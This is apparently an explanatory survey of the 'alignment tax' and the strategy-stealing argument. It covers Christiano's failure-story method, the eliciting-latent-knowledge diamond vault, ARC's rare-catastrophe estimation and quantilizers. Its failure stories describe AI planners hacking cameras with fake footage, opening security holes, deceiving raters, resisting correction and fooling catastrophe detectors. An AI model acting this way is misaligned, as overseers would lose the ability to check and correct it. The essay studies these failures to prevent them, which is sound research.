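| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short refusals, rephrased | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Jia and colleagues | 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 54.5 | 55.9 |
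| Jia and colleagues | 8 billion | Reinforcement learning | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | Corrected safety changes | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | Corrected safety changes | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The studies use different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful. The averages for Jia and colleagues are simple means of their four tests, calculated here for comparison. Sun and colleagues' average also includes general knowledge.

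The choice of benchmarks can determine whether a safety method appears to have an alignment tax. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports one method's effect on five benchmarks for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Every model gained 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. Changes on the other four benchmarks ranged from −3.7 to +3.0 points. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, gained an average of 0.7 points across all five benchmarks but lost an average of 1.4 when TruthfulQA was excluded. Truthfulness is close to what alignment is supposed to improve, so counting it as general capability understates the tax.

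The method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) intervenes earlier, by changing what a model reads about AI while it is first learning from text. Average benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, which the paper calls a minimal tax. That may be a reasonable description for a company choosing a product. In the 99-to-1 case, whether the tax is minimal depends on whether the lost points slow anything that compounds.

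### From these models to far more capable ones

Most of these experiments measure how much getting a model to refuse harmful requests reduces its performance. The humans in the 99-to-1 case need something much harder, an AI that plans freely on their behalf and stays under their control. A model that declines to explain bomb-making might still pursue its own goals when given a year and a budget. The tests are mostly exams with short, checkable answers and don't cover the long projects through which an AI would gain money or political standing. They also leave out the loss in Christiano's particle-accelerator example, where people reject good plans because they can't follow the reasoning.

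The models are small as well. Jia and colleagues warn that models with 70 billion parameters or more might behave differently. Sun and colleagues did train one large model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but the only measure of general ability they report for it is MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which its score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

Extrapolating to larger models could overestimate or underestimate the alignment tax. Anthropic's 2022 result is encouraging, since the tax disappeared as models grew. Canale gives a reason for caution, which is that the burden of controlling a given risk could grow faster than the model. He models this burden as a·N^α, where N is model size. If α is below 1, alignment takes up a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to N, and if α is above 1, a growing share. In his analysis of public data on small text classifiers, the compute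 needed to make them resist attacks grew as N^0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much.

Canale also ran a pilot on language models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He found exponents of −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes that the models expressed. Both are well below 1, although the burden rose more steeply among the larger models. The estimate for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was 0.89 but too uncertain to classify.

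Canale proves that if the total burden is a sum of such terms, measurements on small models will understate how fast it grows in large ones. Suppose, for example, that one risk adds 9·n^0.5 to the burden and another adds n^1.2, where n is size relative to the smallest model. Near n = 1, the first risk makes up 90% of the burden, and the total grows with an exponent of only 0.57. At n = 1,000, the second risk dominates and the exponent is about 1.15. The second risk was present from the start but was too small to affect the trend much. The paper is a single-author preprint and makes no claim about current frontier models, but its mathematical point applies to anyone extrapolating from a small alignment tax.

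*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, recommends measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and usefulness together, without assuming that usefulness must suffer. That seems right, because the results vary so much with the recipe. It is also too early to assume that the loss of usefulness will stay near zero once alignment means more than refusing requests.

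### Could the tax be negative?

If alignment made AI more capable, developers would adopt it out of self-interest. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post written soon after OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models in September 2024, argues that this is plausible and would be better than a tax of zero. According to the post, commercial pressure toward powerful AI is too strong to resist, so the best safety techniques are those that developers need to stay competitive.

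The main example is RLHF, which makes models less toxic and much better at doing what users ask. The released GPT-4 is both safer and more useful than the pretrained version. All the leading developers use RLHF, presumably to avoid falling behind rather than out of concern about extinction. The post also quotes Anthropic's 2022 conclusion that its alignment methods "actually enhance the capabilities of large models". Another example is rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, not just the final answer. The post credits this technique for o1's gains in both ability and resistance to misuse, though one commenter pointed out that OpenAI's public documents didn't confirm that it had trained o1 this way.

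Several commenters thought the GPT-4 example was weaker evidence than it seemed. One observed that a model that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so measures of usefulness and alignment overlap almost by definition. There would be a real alignment tax if, for example, the raw model occasionally produced brilliant code, sometimes with a deliberate back door, while the trained model reliably produced novice code without one.

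Another commenter distinguished RLHF as a technique from the goals it is used for. RLHF raters usually reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. If a developer told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be more capable. Likewise, an AI that checks a plan for both ethical problems and effectiveness takes slightly longer than one that checks only for effectiveness. The authors replied that some techniques can serve either alignment or capability, while others, including RLHF, inherently improve both. This reply is hard to reconcile with the objection, because a developer can use RLHF to train for helpfulness alone.

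Another argument, based on opportunity cost, was that spending on alignment is a tax, even when it improves the model, if the company could buy more capability by spending the money elsewhere. The reply was that an alignment technique might sometimes be the most cost-effective way to get a particular capability. A more theoretical objection was that an agent pursuing one goal must do worse at it if it also has to serve another. The reply was that the agent should be built with other people's interests among its own goals from the beginning. One critic also held that RLHF makes matters worse by covering up failures, so its commercial success is itself a major downside. The reply was that RLHF is far from perfect and won't scale, but that current models would not be better aligned without it.

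The most useful comment distinguished several things that people call the alignment tax. One is how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI on average. Another is how much harder it is to build the nearest safe AI that could transform the world than the nearest dangerous one. The authors agreed that alignment work can make AI more useful on average even if the safe AI is still harder to build.

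The strategy-stealing argument depends on the difference in difficulty. An unaligned AI's developers can adopt the useful parts of an alignment technique and leave out the rest, just as they could train for helpfulness alone. The aligned AI gains an advantage only if the technique's benefit disappears when they do this. The post's best candidates for such a technique are mechanisms resembling human empathy, which would build concern for others into the way an AI reasons. The post calls the whole idea "fairly speculative and optimistic".

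A negative average effect would still help the humans in the 99-to-1 case, because most companies would have no commercial reason to skip alignment. Fewer unaligned AIs would then appear, and the humans would be more likely to start with their 99%.

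## Requiring a method that can align any learning algorithm

Cheap safety training for today's language models would not be enough for the humans in the 99-to-1 case, because someone may later find a system that learns better. Suppose researchers can align architecture A but not architecture B, B learns more from the same data and computing power, and the unaligned AI runs on B. Humans cannot copy its strategy of using B, because an AI of type B would not be working for them. Some may use B anyway. If, for illustration, ten of the 99 human groups did, unaligned AI would hold 11% of the resources before it had grown faster than anyone else.

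Christiano therefore wants a general procedure that could take any black-box learning method and, with few extra resources, produce an aligned AI nearly as capable as the one the method would otherwise produce. A learning method is black-box if developers use it without assuming anything about how the resulting model works inside. Humans could then apply the procedure to architecture B as soon as anyone discovered it, and a better learning method would help both sides equally.

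The symmetry argument does not strictly require a method that can align any learning algorithm. Hubinger's point about relevant rivals implies that nobody has to align a learning method that never produces powerful AI. And if one architecture turned out to be both easy to align and the best at learning, which may happen, researchers could align that one and ignore the rest. But its users would have to keep it ahead of everything their rivals invent, including versions of the same architecture without the features that make it safe. A general procedure would not depend on one architecture staying ahead, but it may be much harder to find, or impossible. In that case, a safe architecture that stays roughly level with its rivals would be very valuable.

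### From prosaic AI to an unaligned benchmark

In 2016 Christiano argued that alignment researchers should focus on what he called prosaic AGI, artificial general intelligence that developers build by scaling up known learning techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He imagined someone using reinforcement learning to run an organization that maximizes its profit. Shareholders and the law could control a weak version of this organization, but a much stronger one might influence governments, extort people and become too powerful for its owners or the police to control.

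Christiano thought an agreement to use only handicapped, controllable AI would be fragile, because a small number of defectors might rapidly overtake the honest majority. On this view, even a 99% majority is insecure if its members have to handicap their AI to keep it aligned.

One objection is that advanced AI might not resemble the learning systems of 2016. Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%. He added that other kinds of AGI would probably use many of the same techniques, and that alignment research matters most if AGI arrives soon, which is also when AGI is most likely to be prosaic. The objection is weaker today because scaled-up learning has become the main route to advanced AI, though a later change of method could strengthen it again.

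He also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing the details. Suppose several architectures are possible and each would need completely different alignment work. Researchers can still bet on the most likely one. If its probability is one in four, they have a one in four chance of doing useful work, so knowing the architecture in advance would make them at most four times as productive. This is a reason to start early, but it doesn't give us reason to expect one procedure to cover every architecture.

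Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that a safe AGI would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every possible approach. He thought that if prosaic AGI can't be aligned, people urgently need to know, because they would then have to rely on coordination to avoid a catastrophe.

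He soon wanted alignment techniques to be competitive, secure, and scalable. A secure technique holds up under adversarial conditions. A scalable one keeps working as the underlying learning improves, which makes it something like a general procedure rather than a technique for one generation of AI. The methods then available for learning what people want did not fully meet any of these standards.

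By 2018 Christiano had described a specific AI system that aligned AI would have to compete with, which he called an unaligned benchmark. In this system, one model predicts what the AI will observe if it takes a given series of actions. People score these predictions, and a second model learns to predict their scores. A planner modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, then searches for the actions with the highest predicted score. He thought a very powerful version could decisively outcompete humans.

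He expected the benchmark to be dangerous for two reasons. The planner might find actions whose results look good to the people scoring them but aren't. Training might also produce networks that perform well on every example seen so far but have the wrong goals, which they then pursue competently in new situations. The research task is to change the design so that it does nothing terrible and remains nearly as good as the original. Comparing against a particular algorithm, rather than whatever the best unaligned AI might be, makes the demand for a small alignment tax much more definite, but the comparison becomes obsolete if developers find a better algorithm.

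### Looking for stories in which a method fails

Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, explained how he looks for such a design. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for preventing this depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow. He wants one that works however those facts turn out. The procedure is roughly this:

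1. Propose an alignment algorithm for the benchmark.
2. Look for a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or makes the AI uncompetitive.
3. Add detail to the story. If it contradicts itself or known facts, drop it. Otherwise, revise or replace the algorithm.
4. If nobody can find such a story, specify the algorithm more precisely and look again.
5. Once the algorithm is fully precise and still has no failure story, build it and test it.

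Christiano rejected an algorithm if he saw no contradiction between a story about how it could fail and what he knew about the world. The story didn't have to be likely, and he was unsure when or whether the failures he described would happen.

His first example is the benchmark trained on human feedback. The model that predicts the future understands the world better than the people who score its predictions, so it can find a plan that gains influence in ways they can't see. For example, the plan could change configuration files to create a security hole and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The attacker then takes over the cameras and feeds them convincing fake footage. The planner chooses this plan because the footage can look better than any real future.

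Iterated amplification is meant to help by having AI assistants point out consequences of a plan that the human missed. In the failure story for this method, an AI learns to model physics by searching through a vast number of possible models. The winning model predicts events on camera and also events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer. But the search is too large for assistants to repeat in small pieces, and it produces too many intermediate results for the AI to store, so the assistants can't find out what the model predicts off camera. People who refuse to use the model lose its economic benefits and fall behind, but if they use it, it may find a plan that hacks the cameras.

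Christiano then tried imitative generalization. This method searches for a model that people can understand, perhaps with help from assistants, and use to predict the data themselves. They could then use the model to work out whether someone had hacked the camera. As a counterexample, he imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads the data off the simulation. Explaining how the atoms relate to things like people and diamonds would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave the explanation out.

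This story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. But a modified story worked just as well. The AI's model could be less detailed than an atom-level simulation and still use concepts that are lower-level than human ones, or simply alien. Christiano concluded that this could really happen and went back to looking for a better algorithm.

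If every alignment algorithm fails in some story, Paul Christiano may add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which requires aligned AI only to match unaligned rivals and excludes stories in which matching them isn't enough. If an alignment method works only under this assumption, it hasn't been shown to work when copying rivals' strategies fails.

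### Is the worst case the right standard?

A method could fail in an exotic story and still work in every system that people build. Christiano accepts that he has set a much higher standard than practice may require, and that meeting it may be impossible. He argues for trying on practical grounds, since thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in experiments. Researchers can also use simple, extreme cases, because the algorithm is supposed to work there too, and they can start before anyone knows what advanced AI will look like.

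He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50%. He is optimistic partly because he thinks researchers in theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records a similar view, that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a century or provably impossible. He admits that alignment is less precise than those problems, because nobody has defined a "plausible story".

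Christiano also has an intuition that egregious misalignment should be avoidable, whatever neural networks turn out to be like. One commenter found this bizarre, arguing that misalignment is the default result of optimizing for almost anything and that nobody can yet write down a system that avoids it. Christiano compared such misalignment to opening a compressed file and finding that the computer has started sending every keystroke to a stranger. Insecure software may be the default, but he would still expect a competent programmer to prevent this, however compression works. The comparison explains his intuition but doesn't show that it is right, because programmers already know how to write a safe program for opening files.

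Rohin Shah liked the general approach but wasn't sure he could apply it himself. He could object to any algorithm that people can't fully control what patterns of thought it learns or how these will work in new circumstances. Christiano answered that a story of failure has to be more concrete, explaining what the model learned, why it did well in training, and why it later kills people. Sometimes the details show that another model would have done better in training, so the story no longer holds. He agreed that deciding when a story is detailed enough takes judgment. Shah thought he didn't share the intuitions needed to use the method, which suggests that two careful researchers could reach different verdicts on the same algorithm.

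Surviving the worst-case search would not show that a method is efficient enough to be competitive. A theoretical argument might show that aligned training is harder than ordinary training only by a bounded factor, but Christiano notes that it "really matters" whether that factor is 1.01 or 101. Researchers would have to measure it and track how it changes as models grow. He expects that applied work will eventually outweigh theory by orders of magnitude, and he thinks the two should proceed in parallel, partly because there may be no big theoretical insight to find. So the worst-case search is a way to choose what to build, and it gives no reason to discard a technique that already works on current models.

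### The guarded diamond

Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center to work on ways to align future machine learning systems with human interests (Filan, 2021). In December 2021 he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published the Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge, which reduces the hacked-camera problem to a question about a single object.

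An AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and the AI picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. A thief might take the diamond and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. People watching the forecast video would see nothing wrong. But the predictor may have had to represent the theft to forecast the video correctly. In that case, the predictor contains the information that the diamond was stolen, and the problem is to extract it.

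The obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. They hope to get a direct translator, which answers from the predictor's own representation of the diamond, but they could get a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers when people can tell what happened, so both fit the training data equally well. They differ in the case of the screen, where the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

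One proposed fix is to penalize complicated reporters. The predictor already represents the diamond, so looking it up should be simpler than modelling how a person thinks. A counterexample is a predictor that represents the world in concepts very different from ours. As the predictor becomes more sophisticated, the translation into human terms may keep getting longer, while a model of human belief stays about the same size. Eventually the human simulator is the simpler reporter, so the penalty selects it.

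Another proposal is for people to learn what the predictor knows. With the help of AI, they could do science until they understood the harder cases well enough to label them correctly. This might expose the thief with the screen. However, training might discover facts about the world much more efficiently than any process of human research. People would then need far more resources to check the predictor than to train it, or they would have to use a weaker predictor that they already understood.

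The report rejects this second proposal because it would take too long, whereas the complexity penalty fails because it can select a dishonest reporter. In the 99-to-1 case, each new generation of predictors would require another round of research, so the delay would recur. How much the delay matters depends on the size of the gap between training and human science, and the counterexample shows only that the gap could be very large.

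The report did not find a solution that survived its own counterexamples. It also did not show that ordinary training produces human simulators. A developer might train a reporter with a complexity penalty and get honest answers every time. But the developer couldn't check this in the cases that matter, where people don't know the answer themselves.

### Estimating what a network does without running it

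The Center then turned to explaining why networks behave as they do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* describes this work as a search for a new proof system. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu proposed a framework for estimating quantities by deduction, without requiring the certainty of a proof. Such an estimate starts from simple assumptions, such as two events being independent, and changes when someone points out a reason they are dependent.

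The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports that in 2025 the Center adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output better than one can by running it on random inputs. This goal matters for alignment because of rare catastrophes. Suppose developers build a detector that labels an AI's outputs as catastrophic or not, and then train the AI to make catastrophic outputs less likely. If a catastrophe occurs once in a trillion inputs, random testing will almost never find one, so the training will have no catastrophic examples to learn from.

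Understanding the structure of a system can make the probability of rare events much easier to estimate. In the Center's example, the detector signals a catastrophe only if three conditions are all true. The conditions are independent and each is true on one input in a million, so the probability that all three are true is one in 10^18. Random testing would need about 10^18 inputs to find one that triggers the detector, but about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

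The explanations the Center wants could be as large as the network itself and would usually be far too complicated for people to follow, so an algorithm would read them instead. Most interpretability research, by contrast, tries to give people a partial understanding of a network. The Center's approach suits the demand for generality because nobody has to recognize human concepts inside the model.

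The Center's main conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network with parameters θ, and let ε be the desired precision. Averaging M's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate of its mean whose expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 inputs and an error of one ten-thousandth of the variance. The Center conjectures that every architecture has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, if it is also given a suitable explanation whose length is at most a constant multiple of θ's. The estimator must be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not formally defined, but which roughly means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples.

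The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could just state the answer. The Center's revised version gives the network a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen contexts. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

A further version of the conjecture is about finding the explanation. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that runs alongside it and takes at most a constant multiple of its time. This is close to the original demand for a procedure that works with any learning method, but the conjecture is only that a suitable estimator exists for each architecture, and someone would still have to find it.

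The Center says that if finding the explanation takes as long as training, the alignment tax is 100%, which it calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe." That could be true for the humans in the 99-to-1 case. If everyone's computing budget doubled every year, humans who spent half of theirs on explanations would train each model a year later than they otherwise could, and the delay would stay at one year. But if slower progress in AI also reduced the growth of their budget, the delay would increase. The formal conjecture is also less reassuring than the 100% figure, since a "constant multiple" could be 101.

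In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. An MLP passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies them by a table of weights and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The weights in these networks were random, as they are before training. A network's width is the number of units in each layer.

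Their algorithm estimates the network's average output without running the network on any input. It starts with the known distribution of inputs, a bell curve, and calculates approximately how each layer changes it. It describes the distribution at each layer using cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the next are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The average at the last layer is the estimate. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks.

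Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error ε, the time their algorithm needs grows as n/ε², where n is the network's width, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. Their algorithm is therefore always faster when the network is wide enough. The proof covers polynomial functions between the layers, but the experiments mostly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

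At width 256, the best versions of the algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked the highest cumulants in the experiment. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the algorithms often do worse than sampling because nobody has optimized the code for the hardware.

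The results for rare events are more relevant to catastrophes. Wu and colleagues compared their method with sampling 5,695 test inputs, which takes a similar amount of computation. Such sampling is useless for an event much rarer than one in 5,695. Their method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. They also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

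Trained networks are a much harder problem. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, from each stage of training to the next, is still missing. The values inside random networks stay close enough to bell curves for the method to work, but training can make particular departures from those curves important. The Center suspects that the estimator will need advice about which departures to track, and that a second algorithm could update this advice after every training step. Its 2025 account lists progress on trained two-layer MLPs and on some random problems outside neural networks. These are all very far from a frontier language model, whose inputs also have no simple mathematical distribution.

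Other researchers have taken up parts of the programme. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed a type of random network as a test case for another of the Center's conjectures, about the limits of interpretability. In 2026, the Center ran a public contest to estimate the average activity of units in random MLPs. Stewart and Xie (2026) entered a method, described in *Structure-Aware Estimation for Random ReLU MLPs*, that first sorts the units into those almost certain to be active, those almost certain to be inactive, and the uncertain rest. Their method shows that researchers can exploit a network's structure in more than one way, at least before training.

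A good estimator for trained networks would not solve the problem that the vault illustrates. The Center's scheme relies on a detector to recognize catastrophic outputs, and a model cleverer than the detector might fool it. Even an accurate estimate that such a model triggers the detector once in 10^18 inputs would then give people little reason to trust the model. The Center thinks its agenda can deal with this too, but the published results are about estimating rare events, not recognizing catastrophes that people can't see.

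## Testing whether an AI serves hard-to-state goals equally well

The first case on Christiano's list is that people can build smart AI but can't align it. This covers AI that turns against its owners and AI that obeys them but is much better at some goals than at others. Developers train AI on what they can measure, and clicks and profit are easier to measure than wellbeing or sound judgement. If AI is better at raising profit than wellbeing, people who mainly want profit will gain influence relative to people whose goals are harder to measure, even if every AI does what its owner asks.

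Hubinger imagines Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, with an AI that tries to do whatever he tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving these other goals, he might give it a lot of power without realizing that the other goals will be neglected in the long run. Or he might see the danger and go ahead anyway, because Google's competitors use similar systems.

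One critic asked Hubinger why people couldn't tell the AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it understands the others. They could, but holding back is an alignment tax if rivals don't do it. The strategy-stealing answer is to have the AI earn money now and let people decide later what to spend it on. That works if they keep control of the money and the AI hasn't ruined what they would have spent it on. An AI that is good at raising reported profit may be bad at ensuring either condition.

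### Optimization power

To find out whether an AI favours some goals, evaluators need a way to compare its success at earning money with its success at making people healthier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a suitable unit in 2008 in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Evaluators rank all possible outcomes from worst to best, find the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction. An outcome in the top 1/1,024 represents 10 bits of optimization power, and one in the top millionth represents about 20.

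In December 2020 Hubinger adapted this measure to whole models by comparing them with quantilizers, a kind of agent that Jessica Taylor had devised. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, or prior, which gives each possible policy a probability. It ranks the policies by their expected success at a goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their prior probabilities. This is roughly like drawing 1/q policies from the prior and keeping the best.

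Suppose, for illustration, that there are eight equally likely policies, which earn profits of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80.

| q | Profits of the policies it picks from | Average profit | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight | 45 | 0 bits |
| 1/2 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 | 1 bit |
| 1/4 | 70, 80 | 75 | 2 bits |
| 1/8 | 80 | 80 | 3 bits |

A model's optimization power for a goal is −log₂ q, where q is the largest fraction at which a quantilizer does at least as well as the model. (Hubinger wrote "smallest", but reducing q never makes a quantilizer worse, so the definition only works with the largest.) A model that earns 75 on average therefore has 2 bits of optimization power for profit.

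Now suppose the same eight policies score from 1 to 8 on wellbeing, and the same training procedure, aimed at wellbeing, produces a model that averages 6.5. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 has the same average, so the model has 1 bit of power for wellbeing. The procedure therefore produces more power for profit than for wellbeing, and we can tell this without assigning wellbeing a monetary value.

Hubinger requires that the procedure not favour some human goals over others. Let train(U) be the model that the procedure produces for goal U, and let Y be the set of goals that people might want an AI to pursue. The procedure is compatible with strategy-stealing if the standard deviation of train(U)'s power for U, across the goals in Y, is small. In the example, the standard deviation is half a bit. Hubinger had earlier called nearly the same property value-neutrality.

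His condition applies to a single AI or training procedure, whereas Christiano's assumption is about a world with many competing agents. The condition still matters, then, if one developer is far ahead or if all powerful AIs are alike.

However, the condition is not enough for the 99-to-1 case, because an AI that is equally weak at every human goal would meet it. To compare humans with an unaligned AI that makes paperclips, evaluators would have to add paperclips to the list of goals and measure the best AI anyone could build for making them. The standard deviation can also be small even when one goal among many is badly served. If an AI had 20 bits of power for each of 99 goals and 5 bits for the hundredth, the standard deviation would be only about 1.5 bits. Reporting the largest gap would be safer.

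A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that his measure ignores effort, such as the number of attempts an optimizer makes. For example, an AI could reach 20 bits for both profit and wellbeing but need a hundred times as much computing power for wellbeing. That AI would meet Hubinger's condition and still give an advantage to people who want profit, so evaluators should compare goals using the same amount of computing power for each.

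### Choosing the prior

The results depend heavily on the prior. Yudkowsky noted that people give little credit for solutions they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find them. Similarly, if the prior consisted mostly of plans that successful companies already use, an excellent business plan would represent very few bits, while an equally impressive plan for improving wellbeing might represent many because the prior contained fewer good plans for that goal.

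Hubinger suggested a universal prior, which gives more probability to policies with shorter descriptions. This gives k bits of power a fairly concrete meaning. A critic of quantilizers argued that a quantilizer with k bits does about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to policies with descriptions of at most k bits, give or take a constant. A k-bit policy has a prior probability of roughly 2⁻ᵏ, so the top 2⁻ᵏ of policies are all at least as good. Conversely, a computer can generate a long list of random policies. One of the first 2ᵏ or so will probably be in the top 2⁻ᵏ, and its position in the list takes only about k bits to write down.

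The universal prior can also give strange results. One commenter imagined a very simple universe in which someone writes a policy in a prominent place. The policy could be trillions of pages long and still have a short description, namely "whatever is written there".

Another commenter raised the more practical problem that a policy pursuing a complicated goal may have to include a description of the goal, which makes the policy less probable under the prior. Suppose that describing wellbeing takes 20 more bits than describing profit. Policies that serve wellbeing well are then about a million times rarer, and an AI that is equally good at both goals appears 20 bits more powerful at wellbeing. An AI that is worse at wellbeing could therefore appear equally good at both, which is the mistake the test is supposed to prevent. Hubinger agreed that evaluators should correct for the length of the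 goal's description.

He also excluded goals that many policies satisfy equally well. If half of all policies achieve a goal perfectly, even a perfect AI scores only 1 bit on it. To avoid this, he required that a more selective quantilizer always do strictly better.

Another suggestion was to measure how easily people can retarget a system. On this view, a system is compatible with strategy-stealing if people can redirect it to many different goals without reducing its power, and the size of the change required is a separate measure. The suggestion fits Christiano's idea of flexible influence well, because humans who are still undecided will want to change their AI's goals later. An AI that needs only a new instruction is much more useful to them than one that needs a year of retraining, even if both end up equally powerful.

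Retargetability has a possible drawback. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that decision-makers with this property tend to seek power, and its analysis includes quantilizers. The humans in the 99-to-1 case want their AI to gain power, but only on their behalf. Hubinger's condition measures only how well an AI can pursue a goal, so an AI could meet it and still not hand over the power it gains.

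Hubinger hoped that work on value-neutrality would also help researchers separate an AI's search for plans from its objective, which would make alignment easier to verify. His critic doubted that anyone could separate them cleanly, and wasn't sure that value-neutral optimization means anything apart from a particular environment. The second doubt seems right, because in an economy that pays for clicks, even a perfectly impartial AI will gain influence more easily through clicks than through good judgement.

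### Using a quantilizer as the AI

Hubinger uses quantilizers only for measurement, but Taylor designed them as a safer kind of AI. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If it maximizes its profit, it might choose a bizarre and disastrous plan, whereas a quantilizer whose base distribution reflects what people are likely to do will seldom choose a plan that people would hardly ever consider.

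*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The apple is probably safe even if nobody has inspected it. But someone who searches hard for the apple that looks best by a flawed standard might end up choosing only among bad ones.

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, because it can make any action at most 1/q times as likely. This holds for every kind of harm, even kinds nobody has thought of. Choosing from the top 10% multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. Among all agents that satisfy this limit, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score on its goal.

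This guarantee weakens as the AI becomes more competitive. A quantilizer with k bits of power relative to its base distribution has q = 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit doubles the limit on expected harm. If a policy drawn from the base distribution has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster, the guaranteed limit is about one in a million for a quantilizer with 10 bits and about one in a thousand for one with 20 bits. If the unaligned AI has 40 bits, a quantilizer that matches it has no useful guarantee.

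Expected harm can also compound when a quantilizer makes repeated decisions. With q = 1/8, two separate decisions can multiply it by 64, and ten can multiply it by about a billion. To limit the increase to a factor of 8, the quantilizer has to choose all its actions together, as one plan. In one example, an AI buys or sells a single share every minute. Each trade is ordinary, but another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs the record as a program, so a suitable series of trades could launch a dangerous AI.

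Developers would also need a base distribution they could trust, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where they would get one. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly if ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad results.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that making an agent optimize less strongly is unlikely to be an efficient safety measure, because it restricts all of the agent's planning and execution. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent learns to plan, citing an experiment in which Farquhar and colleagues prevented language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps by training them only on near-term results and on approval of their actions. Such an agent can perform as well as any other over short periods. But the humans in the 99-to-1 case are competing over the long-run future, so they would still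 need another way to match an unaligned AI's long-term plans.

### Inaccessible information

A more basic difficulty with Hubinger's test is that someone has to score the policies on each goal. Evaluators can score them on profit. If they could also score them reliably on wellbeing, developers could train AI on those scores and the gap might never appear. Evaluators could perhaps use substitutes, such as goals that experts can score after months of study, and check how well an AI trained without those scores serves them. But this wouldn't show how well an AI serves goals that nobody can score.

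Christiano calls the underlying problem inaccessible information. A fact is accessible if people can check it directly, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right would also report it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month. Other facts are inaccessible, even if the model in some sense knows them. A model may need a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking to predict what she will say, but people can only check what she says. Similarly, people can read a bank statement but not check who really controls the money.

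He applied this to strategy-stealing. Suppose an unaligned AI has a plan, A, that leads to many paperclips, and an equally good plan, A*, would lead to human flourishing. A* helps humans only if they can recognize it. If training can teach an AI which plans lead to paperclips but not which plans lead to flourishing, the unaligned AI will find A and the humans will miss A*.

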